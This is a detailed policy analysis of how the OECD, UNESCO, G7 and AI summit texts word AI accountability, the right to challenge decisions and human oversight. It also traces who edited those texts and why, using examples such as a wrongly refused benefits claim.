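| Risk management | Under safety | Under accountability | Moved |
| Responsible business conduct | Only in the preamble | AI actors should adopt it | New |
| Co-operation with suppliers, users and others | Absent | "as appropriate" | New |
| Risks listed | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias; human rights, including safety, security and privacy; labour and intellectual property rights | Longer list, but narrower on bias |

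Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later work out why it produced a particular result. The OECD barely edited this clause, which still begins "To this end", but moving it changed what those words refer to. In 2019 the purpose of the records was to keep systems robust, secure and safe. Now it is accountability for all the principles, so a lender should be able to trace whether its credit model treated applicants fairly as well as whether it worked. The OECD intended this change, explaining in its five-year report that keeping such records and managing risks matter for all five values-based principles and at every stage of a system's life. The move therefore strengthened the clause slightly, and it also raised accountability's share of the rules in Giardini and Fritz's count.

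The most substantial addition is "responsible business conduct". The OECD uses this term to mean that companies should identify, prevent and deal with harm they cause or contribute to, including through their suppliers and customers. The details are in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which the OECD cited in the preamble in 2019 but not in the principles. Governments that adhere to the guidelines run offices that hear complaints about companies and offer mediation, but these offices can't order a company to pay anyone. A trade union that brings such a complaint about an AI system can now cite principle 1.5 as well.

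The request for co-operation reflects how companies build AI products. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software from a firm that adapted another company's model. In 2019 the OECD asked each of them to manage risks according to its own role. It now says they should also work with each other and with "suppliers of AI knowledge and AI resources". The OECD defines "AI knowledge" but not "AI resources". Its five-year report lists hardware providers and investors among those AI actors may need to work with, which suggests a broad meaning. But the clause is addressed to AI actors, so a chipmaker that isn't one has no duty under it to answer the hospital's questions.

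AI actors already had to respect labour rights under the Recommendation's human rights principle. In 2024, the OECD added a request to manage risks to those rights systematically. It has since published due diligence guidance on what responsible business conduct means for AI. According to NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the first step is for a company to build such conduct into its policies and management systems. The guidance is much more useful to a company than the principle's brief wording, because it gives seven practical examples for those policies and lists the matching articles of the European Union's AI Act.

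Unions and campaigners wanted the OECD's due diligence guidance to go further. TUAC's *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* criticises it for not acknowledging the role of collective bargaining in regulating AI, and calls for clear steps for companies to reduce harm to human rights. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the campaign network OECD Watch is disappointed that the final text doesn't identify the many risks to people and the environment, but still considers it useful. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, and OECD Watch had lobbied for two years for stronger wording. Their complaint is still fair, because a company can't easily manage risks to labour rights if nobody has told it what they are.

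The five-year report also shows that the OECD deliberately changed "bias" to "harmful bias" in the list of risks, so that the clause would cover harmful bias "rather than all bias". It then changed recommendation 2.1(b), on datasets for research, to match. The narrowing is probably smaller than the word "harmful" suggests, because the OECD's examples include bias that "reinforces stereotypes", which can happen without an identifiable victim.

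None of these edits specifies to whom AI actors are accountable. The OECD's report describes accountability as the expectation that organisations or individuals will "be held responsible", without saying by whom. If something goes wrong, they should take action "to ensure a better outcome in the future", which helps people affected later more than those already harmed. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, notes that the Recommendation has no explicit provisions on oversight, and that whether AI actors have to comply depends on how each adherent implements it. An inspector might therefore review a company's traceability records in a country with an active regulator, but perhaps nobody would ask to see them in a country without one.

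### The right to challenge a decision

The G20 annex keeps the OECD's 2019 provision that people who challenge a decision should get plain information. In 2024 the OECD changed the purpose of providing that information.

| Question | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get plain information? | People adversely affected | Everyone affected |
| What is it for? | Challenging the outcome | Understanding the output |
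| What should it cover? | "the factors, and the logic" | "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" |
| When? | No qualifier of its own | "where feasible and useful" |
| What should people get for a challenge? | The plain information above | "information" |

If an employer's software rejects a job applicant and she challenges the decision, the employer could, under the 2024 wording, answer with a technical document instead of a plain explanation. She could object that a document only an engineer can read doesn't enable her to do anything, and the employer could reply that her lawyer can hire an engineer to read it.

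The "and/or" in the new list matters almost as much as the qualifier, because even an employer that accepts that a plain explanation is feasible could describe where the data came from and leave out the logic. "Useful" is even vaguer, because the OECD doesn't specify whether the information has to be useful to the applicant or to the employer.

The edit also has benefits. An applicant who got the job should now receive plain information, if that is feasible and useful, whereas in 2019 the OECD asked only that she be able to understand the result. The clause now covers "content" as well, which includes AI-generated text and images. By the five-part test, the OECD redirected plain information from people with a grievance to everyone affected, and weakened the clause for those with a grievance.

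The OECD presents the edit as a clarification. It lists "clarifying the information AI actors should provide" among the aims of the 2024 revision, and its five-year report recommends "some clarifications" about what to tell the public, people affected and people harmed. Neither document explains why a plain explanation should no longer be part of the basis for a challenge.

The new qualifier is defensible for large language models. They produce their answers through billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet fully explain their logic in plain language. The 2019 clause, written before such models were in wide use, called for something their developers couldn't supply. But the OECD could have limited the exception to systems like these. As written, it also covers a simple scoring formula that would fit on one page, and many of the decisions people most want to challenge, such as those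 about loans or benefits, can be made with simple formulas.

In some places, people lose little from the OECD's edit because they also have legal rights. The OECD's report cites Norway's Public Administration Act, under which public bodies must explain decisions about specific individuals. It also claims that Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation establishes a "right to explanation". That is a loose description, because the article gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene. People in countries that rely on the principles alone could lose more from the edit.

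The change from "outcome" to "output" could also narrow the clause. Suppose the software gives the applicant 41 points out of 100, and the employer rejects everyone below 50. The score is an output, so she can challenge it. The employer chose the cut-off and could argue that it is outside the clause. However, the OECD's definition of an AI system includes "decisions" among its outputs, so the clause covers a rejection by the software itself. The drafters made the same change in the traceability clause and probably just wanted the wording to match the definition.

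Giardini and Fritz describe both edits as the reverse of what the official texts show. They write that plain information now relates to challenging AI outcomes "rather than understanding" them, and that the OECD generally changed "output" to "outcome". Anyone who relied on their summary would conclude that the OECD had strengthened the right to challenge.

In both versions of the principle, the OECD asks for information that makes a challenge possible, but it does not ask for a person or office to receive the challenge, a deadline for an answer, or a correction if the applicant is right.

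### Who answers to whom outside the OECD

| Text | Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | AI actors, according to their roles | Working systems, the other principles, risk management | Not specified |
| UNESCO, 2021 | AI actors and states | Decisions and actions based on AI, and their effects | People affected; national authorities |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Organisations developing advanced AI | Disclosure of capabilities, limits, incidents and policies | The public, other developers, governments and researchers |
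| Bletchley, 2023 | "all relevant actors" | Plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Not specified |

UNESCO's text fills the gap in the OECD's right to challenge. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated member of staff at the company or public body concerned, who can review and correct the decision.

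UNESCO is also firmer about shared responsibility. The OECD makes each AI actor accountable according to its role, so the employer can blame the software company, which can blame the developer of the underlying model. UNESCO uses roles too, but adds that responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors". At least one of the three companies must therefore be responsible, even if they dispute which. UNESCO also advises states against giving AI systems legal personality, since that status would allow a company to blame the software itself.

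To ensure accountability, UNESCO calls for impact assessments, audits, due diligence and protection for whistleblowers. For example, an impact assessment before launch may show that a benefits system will wrongly flag people with irregular incomes. An audit can check whether it did so in practice, and an employee with legal protection can speak up if managers hide the result. UNESCO asks states to set up frameworks for impact assessment, and to investigate and redress harm through strong enforcement. The OECD's principles don't mention redress.

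UNESCO's Recommendation is a better model for a law than the OECD's text, but it gives nobody a right that a court would enforce. If a state never passes a law on reviewing AI decisions, an applicant has no designated member of staff to write to, and UNESCO can't provide one.

In the Hiroshima code, accountability means disclosure. The G7 asks developers to disclose their risk management policies and to publish transparency reports on all significant new releases of advanced systems, covering each system's capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. Readers can hold a company to what it has published, and a false statement might make it liable under consumer or securities law. But the developer decides which releases are "significant", and the code offers nothing specific to people harmed by a system.

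The code's wording on incidents is weaker. Developers should "work towards" sharing information about them with one another, governments, civil society and academics, so a company that shares nothing in a given year can still say it is working towards doing so. There is also no full agreement on what counts as an incident. The OECD has proposed definitions but left each jurisdiction free to determine which incidents they cover. The OECD's incident monitor started from international news reports because many other incidents "are not disclosed publicly", according to the five-year report.

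The G7's disclosure clauses became easier to follow up in February 2025, when the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima process. Developers of advanced AI take part by submitting a report on how they manage risk. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page says a common format should make it easier to compare companies' measures. It can also show where one company answers a question in detail and another avoids it. The OECD's first analysis of the reports, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, far fewer than the 66 countries that supported the Hiroshima process by March 2026.

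Even so, the framework is probably the most important follow-up mechanism any of these texts has produced for companies. Its main limitation is that participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices. Careful developers have more reason to take part than careless ones, so the reports may make the industry look better than it is.

At Bletchley, governments only "encourage" "context-appropriate" transparency and accountability, and only about developers' plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. A company that published a sensible plan and then ignored it would have done what this clause encourages. Six months later, companies made considerably firmer promises on safety thresholds.

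### What governments must report about themselves

The OECD Recommendation makes the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, which consists of government delegates, responsible for reporting. It does not oblige adherents to report on their own conduct, so the governments are accountable mainly to one another.

In 2024, the OECD replaced "regularly" with the ten-year limit between reports and removed its instruction to the committee to "monitor" implementation. The next report is due by May 2029, and the one after that could come as late as 2039. The introductory pages of the current document still refer to reports "regularly thereafter", but the operative text sets the ten-year limit.

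Both edits went against what some adherents had requested. In response to an OECD questionnaire before the revision, some governments recommended new mechanisms for monitoring and reporting on implementation, and others stressed the need for regular reviews because AI was changing so quickly. The OECD published these requests in its five-year report, then adopted a text that contains no instruction to monitor and sets a longer maximum interval.

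In practice the OECD collects information much more often. Twice a year it invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to describe their AI policies in a structured survey. A UN advisory board had suggested a public review of the world's AI policies at least every six months. In comments for the board, the OECD (2024) pointed to this survey and to a "now-annual review" based on it. The five-year report mentions only two such reviews by then, from 2021 and 2023, so "annual" overstated their frequency. The survey shows that monitoring could continue after "monitor" was removed from the text, but it is now easier to end because the Recommendation no longer requires it.

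A survey of this kind measures activity better than compliance, because governments chose what to report and a policy counts whether or not it works. By January 2024, adherents and the European Union had reported 850 initiatives. The five-year report used almost the same sentence, "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents", for each of the five values-based principles. For accountability, the evidence included Canada's proposed AI and data law, which lapsed in January 2025 without being passed.

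The questionnaire was supposed to fill some of the gaps by asking about difficulties. Most of the governments that answered were positive, but some found the principles too general to turn into practical measures. Few governments seem to have answered. According to the notes to the report's charts, a question on the opportunities of generative AI had 17 respondents and one on its risks had seven, when the Recommendation had 46 adherents besides the European Union.

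The OECD has also developed an index that tracks how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. This could put more pressure on governments than a report every ten years, because a minister whose country ranks below its neighbours may have to explain why. The effect will depend on what the index measures. If it mostly counts strategies and initiatives, a government could raise its score by publishing another strategy.

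UNESCO's members have a firmer duty under the organisation's constitution, not the Recommendation itself. Each member must report on what it has done about UNESCO's recommendations at times set by the General Conference, usually every four years. Governments must therefore report on a text they apply voluntarily, though a government that files a thin report, or none, faces no real penalty.

The G20, the G7 and the summit governments have not required themselves to report regularly on how they apply their AI principles. The Hiroshima framework is particularly lopsided because participating companies report publicly on how they manage their risks, while the G7 governments that asked for those reports have no equivalent form for their own use of AI.

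## What happened to human oversight?

In 2019 the OECD gave a human's ability to decide as an example of a safeguard on AI, and in 2024 it changed the example to a human's ability to supervise. The edit probably weakened the clause slightly, but the OECD also extended it to cover misuse and added a clause on overriding harmful systems. UNESCO still wants humans to make the final decision in the most serious cases. In the summit texts, oversight came to mean mostly keeping control of powerful models, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention oversight.

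### Deciding and supervising

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to process housing benefit claims. The system recommends refusing a woman's claim because it counted a one-off gift from her sister as regular income.

If a human decides, an official reads the applicant's file and the system's recommendation, and the agency refuses the claim only if the official agrees. If a human supervises, the system sends out the refusal, while an official monitors its performance, checks some of its decisions and can reverse them. Suppose the system refuses 1,000 claims a week and 2% of those refusals are wrong. An official who checks 50 refusals at random will find, on average, one of the 20 mistakes, and the other 19 will stand unless the applicants complain.

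Having an official decide each case doesn't always protect people better than having a supervisor review the system's decisions. An official who has to sign off 1,000 refusals in a 40-hour week has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may approve whatever the system recommends. A supervisor who looks at many refusals together might notice that the system keeps misreading gifts.

*Human Agency and Oversight*, a reference page on trustworthy AI, lists three forms of oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision. "Human-on-the-loop" usually means monitoring a system as it runs, and "human-in-command" usually means controlling whether and when to use it. Oversight in this usage includes deciding each case, but also much looser arrangements.

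### From "determination" to "agency and oversight"

In both the 2019 and 2024 versions of principle 1.2(b), the OECD asks AI actors for "mechanisms and safeguards". In 2024 it changed its example of these from "capacity for human determination" to "capacity for human agency and oversight". The G20 annex still contains the 2019 phrase.

If "determination" means deciding, the edit weakened the example, because an agency whose officials only check a sample of claims would satisfy the new version but arguably not the old one.

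However, the OECD never defined "determination", and the word has two other possible readings. It can mean self-determination, people's freedom to run their own lives. In that case, the edit replaced it with a near-synonym, "agency", and added "oversight". Or the OECD may have meant supervision all along, since the rationale published with the 2019 wording already referred to "capacity for human intervention and oversight". But UNESCO used both "oversight" and "determination" in a 2021 heading, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference between them, and the OECD could have kept both words too. On balance, the edit seems to have weakened the wording, but this is not certain.

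The change is also small, because neither version strictly requires a human role. Both versions use "such as", which makes a human role only an example, so the welfare agency could choose another safeguard, like regular accuracy tests. The OECD had considered firmer wording in its five-year report, which suggested safeguards "including the capacity for human agency and oversight throughout the AI lifecycle". "Including" would have made oversight a necessary part of the safeguards, but the final text kept "such as".

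The other half of the edit widened the clause to cover risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". Suppose the vendor designed the benefits system to sort claims for officials to review, but the agency started using its scores to refuse people automatically. The 2024 clause includes safeguards against this kind of repurposing, which the 2019 clause didn't mention.

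The five-year report justifies the new wording only by the risk of misuse, from cyberattacks to human error. It doesn't explain why the drafters removed "determination", so they may not have intended to reduce the human role. Giardini and Fritz count the replacement among the "substantial" amendments to the principle, but don't discuss its effect.

### The override clause

The 2024 text has a second provision that appears to concern human control. Under principle 1.4(b), mechanisms should ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The 2019 principles had no equivalent, so the addition strengthened the text. The OECD traced the idea to discussions at Bletchley Park about humans losing control of AI systems.

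The conditions for using these mechanisms are broad. A risk of undue harm is enough, and "undesired behaviour" need not be harmful. But the OECD doesn't specify who has to find the behaviour undesirable, so an agency under pressure to cut spending might not object to a system that refuses too many claims.

The three remedies would also do quite different things for the woman whose claim the agency refused:

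- Overriding the system would get her the money.
- Repairing it would stop it from misreading the next applicant's gift.
- Decommissioning it would prevent further mistakes of this kind, but wouldn't correct hers.

Because of the "and/or", an agency that could only shut down the whole system would arguably comply. It would probably hesitate to shut it down over one mistake, especially if the same system paid everyone else's rent. The word "safely" is useful because it implies that the agency should have a way to keep paying people after a shutdown.

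In the clause, "as appropriate" limits when the mechanisms have to exist, and "as needed" limits when anybody has to use them. The clause also doesn't assign the mechanisms to a particular actor. AI actors are responsible for all five principles, but the vendor and the agency could each assume that the other had built a way to shut the system down. The developer of a model whose weights anybody can download can't decommission the copies, so for these models the clause only works if each operator can shut down its own copy.

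In its introductory summary of the 2024 changes, the OECD describes systems that people can override, repair or decommission "by human interaction". The operative clause, which governs, lacks those words, so software that automatically shuts down another system would satisfy it. Whoever wrote the summary probably added the phrase to explain the clause's purpose. The drafters probably didn't remove it from the clause at the last minute, because the five-year report, dated nine days before the revision, also described the planned clause without it.

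The OECD added the clause because people might lose control of AI, but a company could let a second AI system control the off switch and still comply. An automatic cut-off is sometimes better than a human one, for example when a faulty trading system could lose a fortune before a person could stop it.

### UNESCO on life-and-death decisions

UNESCO devotes a principle to the subject, called "Human oversight and determination". Under its first provision, states should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed, at any stage of a system's life cycle, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The responsible party can therefore be the welfare agency rather than a particular official.

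UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well. They may cede control "in limited contexts", but that choice remains theirs, and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". UNESCO adds that, "as a rule", people should not leave decisions about life and death to AI systems.

Its principle on proportionality is stricter. Where a decision may involve life and death, or its impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, "final human determination should apply". This passage omits "as a rule", which would leave room for an exception. The omission matters for a device such as an implanted defibrillator, which has to decide within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart. Such a device would satisfy the passage only if the doctor's earlier decision to implant it counts as the final human determination.

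The words "difficult to reverse" might also help the benefit applicant. The agency can easily reverse its refusal by paying her later, but if she loses her home in the meantime, the consequences will be difficult to reverse. UNESCO refers to the impact of a decision, so she has a good argument that a human should have made the final decision.

Several of UNESCO's policy recommendations apply these ideas to particular settings. When states regulate AI for health care, they should ensure that humans "always" make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI can assist. This is the firmest wording on human decisions in any of the texts, and it could lead to worse care if a doctor overrules a more accurate system. Courts that use AI should uphold human oversight. People who encounter a system that imitates a human, such as a helpline chatbot, should be able to refuse to deal with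 it and ask for human intervention.

UNESCO's idea of oversight also extends beyond the official at the desk to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". UNESCO says states should have oversight authorities monitor the social and economic impact of sensitive uses, including welfare. Such an authority could find the other 19 mistaken refusals, or at least the pattern behind them. None of the other texts recommends such monitoring as directly.

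### Oversight in the Hiroshima and summit texts

None of the three Hiroshima documents has a clause on human oversight. The nearest terms in the G7 principles for developers are "due process" and "human-centricity", both in a list of values to respect. The G7 may have seen no need to repeat the point, because it was building on the OECD principles, which all its member countries had accepted. The omission matters more in the G7 principles for all AI actors, because those apply to organisations that use advanced AI, such as a welfare agency, and these are the organisations that could have an official review the system's output before it affects an applicant.

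Under the G7 code, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". If the G7 was using the OECD's term, "AI actors" are people and organisations, so the phrase refers to them tampering with a model's safeguards, though it is easy to misread as referring to a model escaping them.

At Bletchley Park, governments mentioned oversight only in passing. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* lists "appropriate human oversight" seventh among ten topics that need to be addressed. The governments called all ten critically important but didn't say who should address them. They warned about "issues of control" with frontier models in a separate passage, which doesn't mention oversight.

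The Seoul ministers both listed models that evade human oversight among the severe risks and wanted to work with developers and deployers on safeguards against misuse and misalignment, "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Their statement, in the copy published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also includes "meaningful human oversight" among the principles for AI safety and security. The OECD had adopted a very similar phrase 19 days earlier. The leaders at Seoul had just welcomed the OECD's revision, although their own declaration doesn't mention oversight.

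"Meaningful" is better wording than "appropriate" or the OECD's unqualified "oversight". If an official approves every refusal without reading the file, the agency can claim to have oversight, but it can hardly call that oversight meaningful.

But the ministers also changed the focus of oversight. UNESCO's clauses mostly protect people from bad decisions, whereas the most detailed Seoul passage protects them from a model that nobody can control. A safeguard against one problem may not prevent the other, since an agency can fully control a system that wrongly refuses benefits. In the same statement, the ministers also praised AI in welfare and other public services, including "automated procedures that enhance citizen experience", without mentioning a human check on them. Their general principle of meaningful oversight would still apply, because it covers current AI as well as frontier AI.

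The Paris statement doesn't mention oversight, and its nearest term is "human-centric". The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention human oversight, human control or human decisions. In the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the word "human" appears only in "human capital" and "human resource development". The declaration encourages the training of public officials, which might make them better at supervising AI, but it doesn't call for them to do so.

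This omission weakened the summit series' wording on human oversight, and a change in signatories can't explain it. Of the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed "meaningful human oversight" in Seoul, 25 are on the embassy's list, including India. Governments were also still using the phrase elsewhere. G20 leaders had included human oversight among the topics that "must be addressed" only three months before the declaration. The hosts had chosen other themes, but a sentence on oversight would have fitted easily in the declaration's section on secure and trusted AI.

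### What each text would require for a refused claim

The table shows how the wording on human oversight and control applies to the woman whose claim the agency's system wrongly refused. It leaves out her separate right to challenge the result.

| Text | What the wording would require |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019; G20 annex | A safeguard, for example the capacity for an official to decide claims |
| OECD, 2024, principle 1.2(b) | A safeguard, for example an official who can monitor refusals and step in; also covers use of the system for the wrong purpose |
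| OECD, 2024, principle 1.4(b) | A way to override, repair or retire the system, "as appropriate" |
| UNESCO, 2021 | A responsible person or body, and an authority to monitor the system's impact; a final human decision if the effects are hard to reverse |
| Hiroshima documents, 2023 | No human oversight |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Nothing specific; oversight is a topic to address |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | No human oversight |
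| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Meaningful human oversight" as a general principle, with no named addressee |
| Paris, 2025 | No human oversight |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No human oversight |

Only UNESCO's wording would clearly support a claimant's demand that an official make the final decision on her claim, and she would still have to show that the refusal had consequences the agency couldn't easily undo. Under the OECD's current text, the agency could reply that an official monitors the system every week, even if that official has never seen her file.

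## Who makes the edits, and why?

Officials make most of the edits to AI principles, often weeks before a minister or head of government endorses the text. The drafting records show when many phrases changed but contain much less information about who asked for the changes, except at UNESCO, where a rapporteur noted which governments had made some of the requests.

### From first draft to consensus

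Groups of experts wrote the first drafts for the OECD and UNESCO, and the host government usually writes the first draft for a summit. Officials from the participating governments then comment and bargain until none of them objects strongly enough to block the text, which diplomats call consensus.

The OECD's experts passed their work to a committee of government delegates. The committee turned it into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it two months later. Before the 2024 revision, the OECD gave reasons for many of the planned changes in its five-year report. It presented the reasons as its own and didn't attribute any change to a particular adherent.

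The best record of the Paris summit negotiations comes from the Council of the European Union. Its *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the European Commission negotiated for the EU. The Commission showed drafts to the member states' delegates on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, invited written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. All the delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). In the copy that the Council circulated on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the number of participating countries is still "XX", but the paragraph on safety already has the wording that leaders endorsed.

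The New Delhi declaration was also nearly finished before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, contains a "revised" text that is almost identical to the final one. It already includes the sentence about "potential security aspects" and all ten uses of "voluntary", though it still has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" for the endorsing countries. Three days later, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) had the same wording. Bargaining between leaders at the summits therefore can't explain why so little on safety remained in either summit's declaration.

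Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi papers show who removed "safety". The word "revised" implies an earlier New Delhi draft, but without it an outsider can't tell whether India left out "safety" from the start or removed it at another government's request. The Paris papers record that delegations gave feedback, but not what they wanted. Even a complete set of drafts might not reveal every government's influence, because a host may leave out a phrase that it expects an important guest to reject.

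### What governments did to UNESCO's draft

UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. By May they had written a first version, UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with a warning that it didn't necessarily represent the views of member states. A public consultation produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts then wrote UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which went to governments in September.

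Governments did most of their negotiating between April and June 2021. Delegates spent more than 40 hours in informal consultations on over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The table compares the September 2020 draft with the text that UNESCO adopted.

| Topic | Experts' draft, 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 | Change |
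|---|---|---|---|
| Use by states | States should apply it | States should apply it "on a voluntary basis" | Weaker |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No ban in the principles | AI should not be used for either | Stronger |
| Final human decision | Life-and-death decisions | Also decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse | Stronger |
| Unwanted harms | "avoided" | Also "addressed, prevented and eliminated" | Stronger |
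| Decisions based on AI | People "have the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" and can ask a designated person for a review | No longer called a right, but more practical help |
| Public authorities' own AI | Authorities "should be required" to assess it | They "should" assess it, and prohibit systems that would violate human rights obligations | Softer verb, wider object |
| International law | States should develop a legal framework for co-operation | No equivalent in the section on co-operation | Weaker |
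| Grounds of discrimination | Sexual orientation and gender identity listed | Neither listed; "any other grounds" added | Less explicit |

Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought this was already implied, but they accepted it. When governments then discussed another paragraph, on how firmly to involve companies, they were reluctant to weaken the text too much, partly because they had just added "voluntary". They still softened the paragraph. The experts had wanted states to ensure the "assumption of responsibilities" by companies and others, but the adopted text asks states to engage them so that they "play their respective roles".

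Governments also rejected several edits that would have weakened the text. Russia and Iran wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights and to add a reference to domestic legislation to a paragraph on open data. A large majority opposed the second change, saying they had an understanding not to weaken the text.

The rapporteur's report is less helpful about some of the most important changes, and doesn't mention the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. GPD, a civil society group that follows digital policy, listed the ban among the improvements in the final text, so it was probably added between April and June 2021, but its sponsor is unknown. In April, GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) had criticised the draft for requiring a final human decision only in matters of life and death. Governments then widened that clause, perhaps in response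 to GPD or perhaps because some of them already had the same concern. GPD still considered the final wording too weak, because it wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

The experts' draft cited the OECD Recommendation and the G20 AI Principles in its preamble, but the adopted text cites neither. The record shows that negotiators moved the paragraph with these citations, along with two others, to an annex of the rapporteur's report because they wanted to avoid long lists. Someone who compared only the draft and the final text could mistake the change for a disagreement.

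### Does wider agreement weaken a text?

A text seems likely to become weaker as more governments have to accept it, since each can demand the removal of whatever it dislikes. The New Delhi declaration, which has about 90 endorsers and does not mention safety or human rights, fits this prediction.

Wording does not always get weaker when more states have to agree on it. Far more states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation than the OECD's, yet UNESCO's has a stricter safety standard, an outright ban and clauses on redress. The two organisations differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how the number of states affects the wording. The UNESCO drafts provide a better test because the same text went from a group of 24 experts to a negotiation among 102 states. Governments weakened some clauses and strengthened others. Small groups can also drop "safety", as the G7 did at Kananaskis.

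UNESCO's procedure probably helped. The chair persuaded governments to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to them and preserved the "effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". A government that lost an argument could have its objection recorded in the rapporteur's report. Singapore did this over a clause on sharing code and datasets, and Japan noted that it didn't want to rule out discussing legal personality for AI. A government that dislikes a summit statement can usually only sign it or stay off the list.

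UNESCO's negotiators didn't need the agreement of the United States, which was only an observer. A host has a harder task if it wants the signature of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. The number of signatories therefore seems to matter less than which countries the host needs to sign.

### The addressee and the host

One might expect governments to demand more from others than from themselves, as they do in the Hiroshima code and in some of UNESCO's edits. In the experts' draft of the UNESCO text, governments were "obliged to demonstrate equity" between people in cities and rural areas, and advanced countries had an "obligation of solidarity" with poorer ones. In the adopted text, states "should promote" equity, and the obligation to poorer countries is now a "responsibility".

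But UNESCO's members also gave themselves new work. The experts had written that it "must always be possible" to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or legal entity, without specifying who should make it possible. Governments changed this to "Member States should ensure" that it is possible. "Should" is weaker than "must", but the new wording makes member states responsible. Whom a text addresses explains part of the drift in wording, and explains it better for the G7 than for UNESCO.

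The host's agenda explains changes of topic well. France chose five themes for Paris: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. All five are reflected in the statement, but thresholds for severe risks were not among them. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that companies' safety frameworks and emerging security threats were discussed at hastily organised events in hotels around the city. He was a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley agenda, but the statement's wording is consistent with his account.

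The host's priorities are less useful for explaining how strong a clause is, and they can change. France had the same president when it held the G7 presidency in 2026, but the leaders' text included frontier models again.

### New technology

The OECD's revisions are the clearest case of wording changing because of technology. When the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in 2023, it had in mind generative AI as well as systems that have implicit objectives or keep evolving after deployment. In 2024 it cited the rise of generative AI as the reason for new wording on misinformation and intellectual property.

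The edits depended on what drafters wanted as well as on changes in technology. In the 2023 definition, the OECD replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to match the wording of other international processes. Technology also can't explain why "risk" disappeared from the summit declarations between Bletchley and New Delhi, since AI systems became much more powerful over the same period.

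### Policy change at home

National and regional policy also influenced the OECD's revision. The OECD recommended adding privacy to the heading of its human rights principle to match the priorities of its members and the G7, including those in the EU's proposed AI Act and in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. So if a country's law later resembles the principles, the OECD may have copied the law.

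The change of US president affected the summits more than any other domestic political change. The United States had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under Joe Biden. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, six days after EU delegates first discussed a draft of the Paris statement, and three weeks later the United States refused to sign it.

The US government gave no official explanation, according to the Law Gazette. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW, the German broadcaster, seems to have treated the speech as the explanation, since it described the British government as "less forthcoming" about its reasons. But Vance was setting out general policy and didn't identify which sentence of the non-binding statement was unacceptable.

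The more specific American reasons come from press reports. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the United States had raised concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". RUSI's commentary cites a report in The Times that the United States had stipulated no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If this second-hand account of a private demand is accurate, France largely refused it. The Paris statement refers to the UN several times and to AI's effects on the environment. It doesn't mention existential risk, but neither did the Bletchley Declaration.

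The United Kingdom did give reasons for not signing. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much" of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street added that the text didn't reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the first two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

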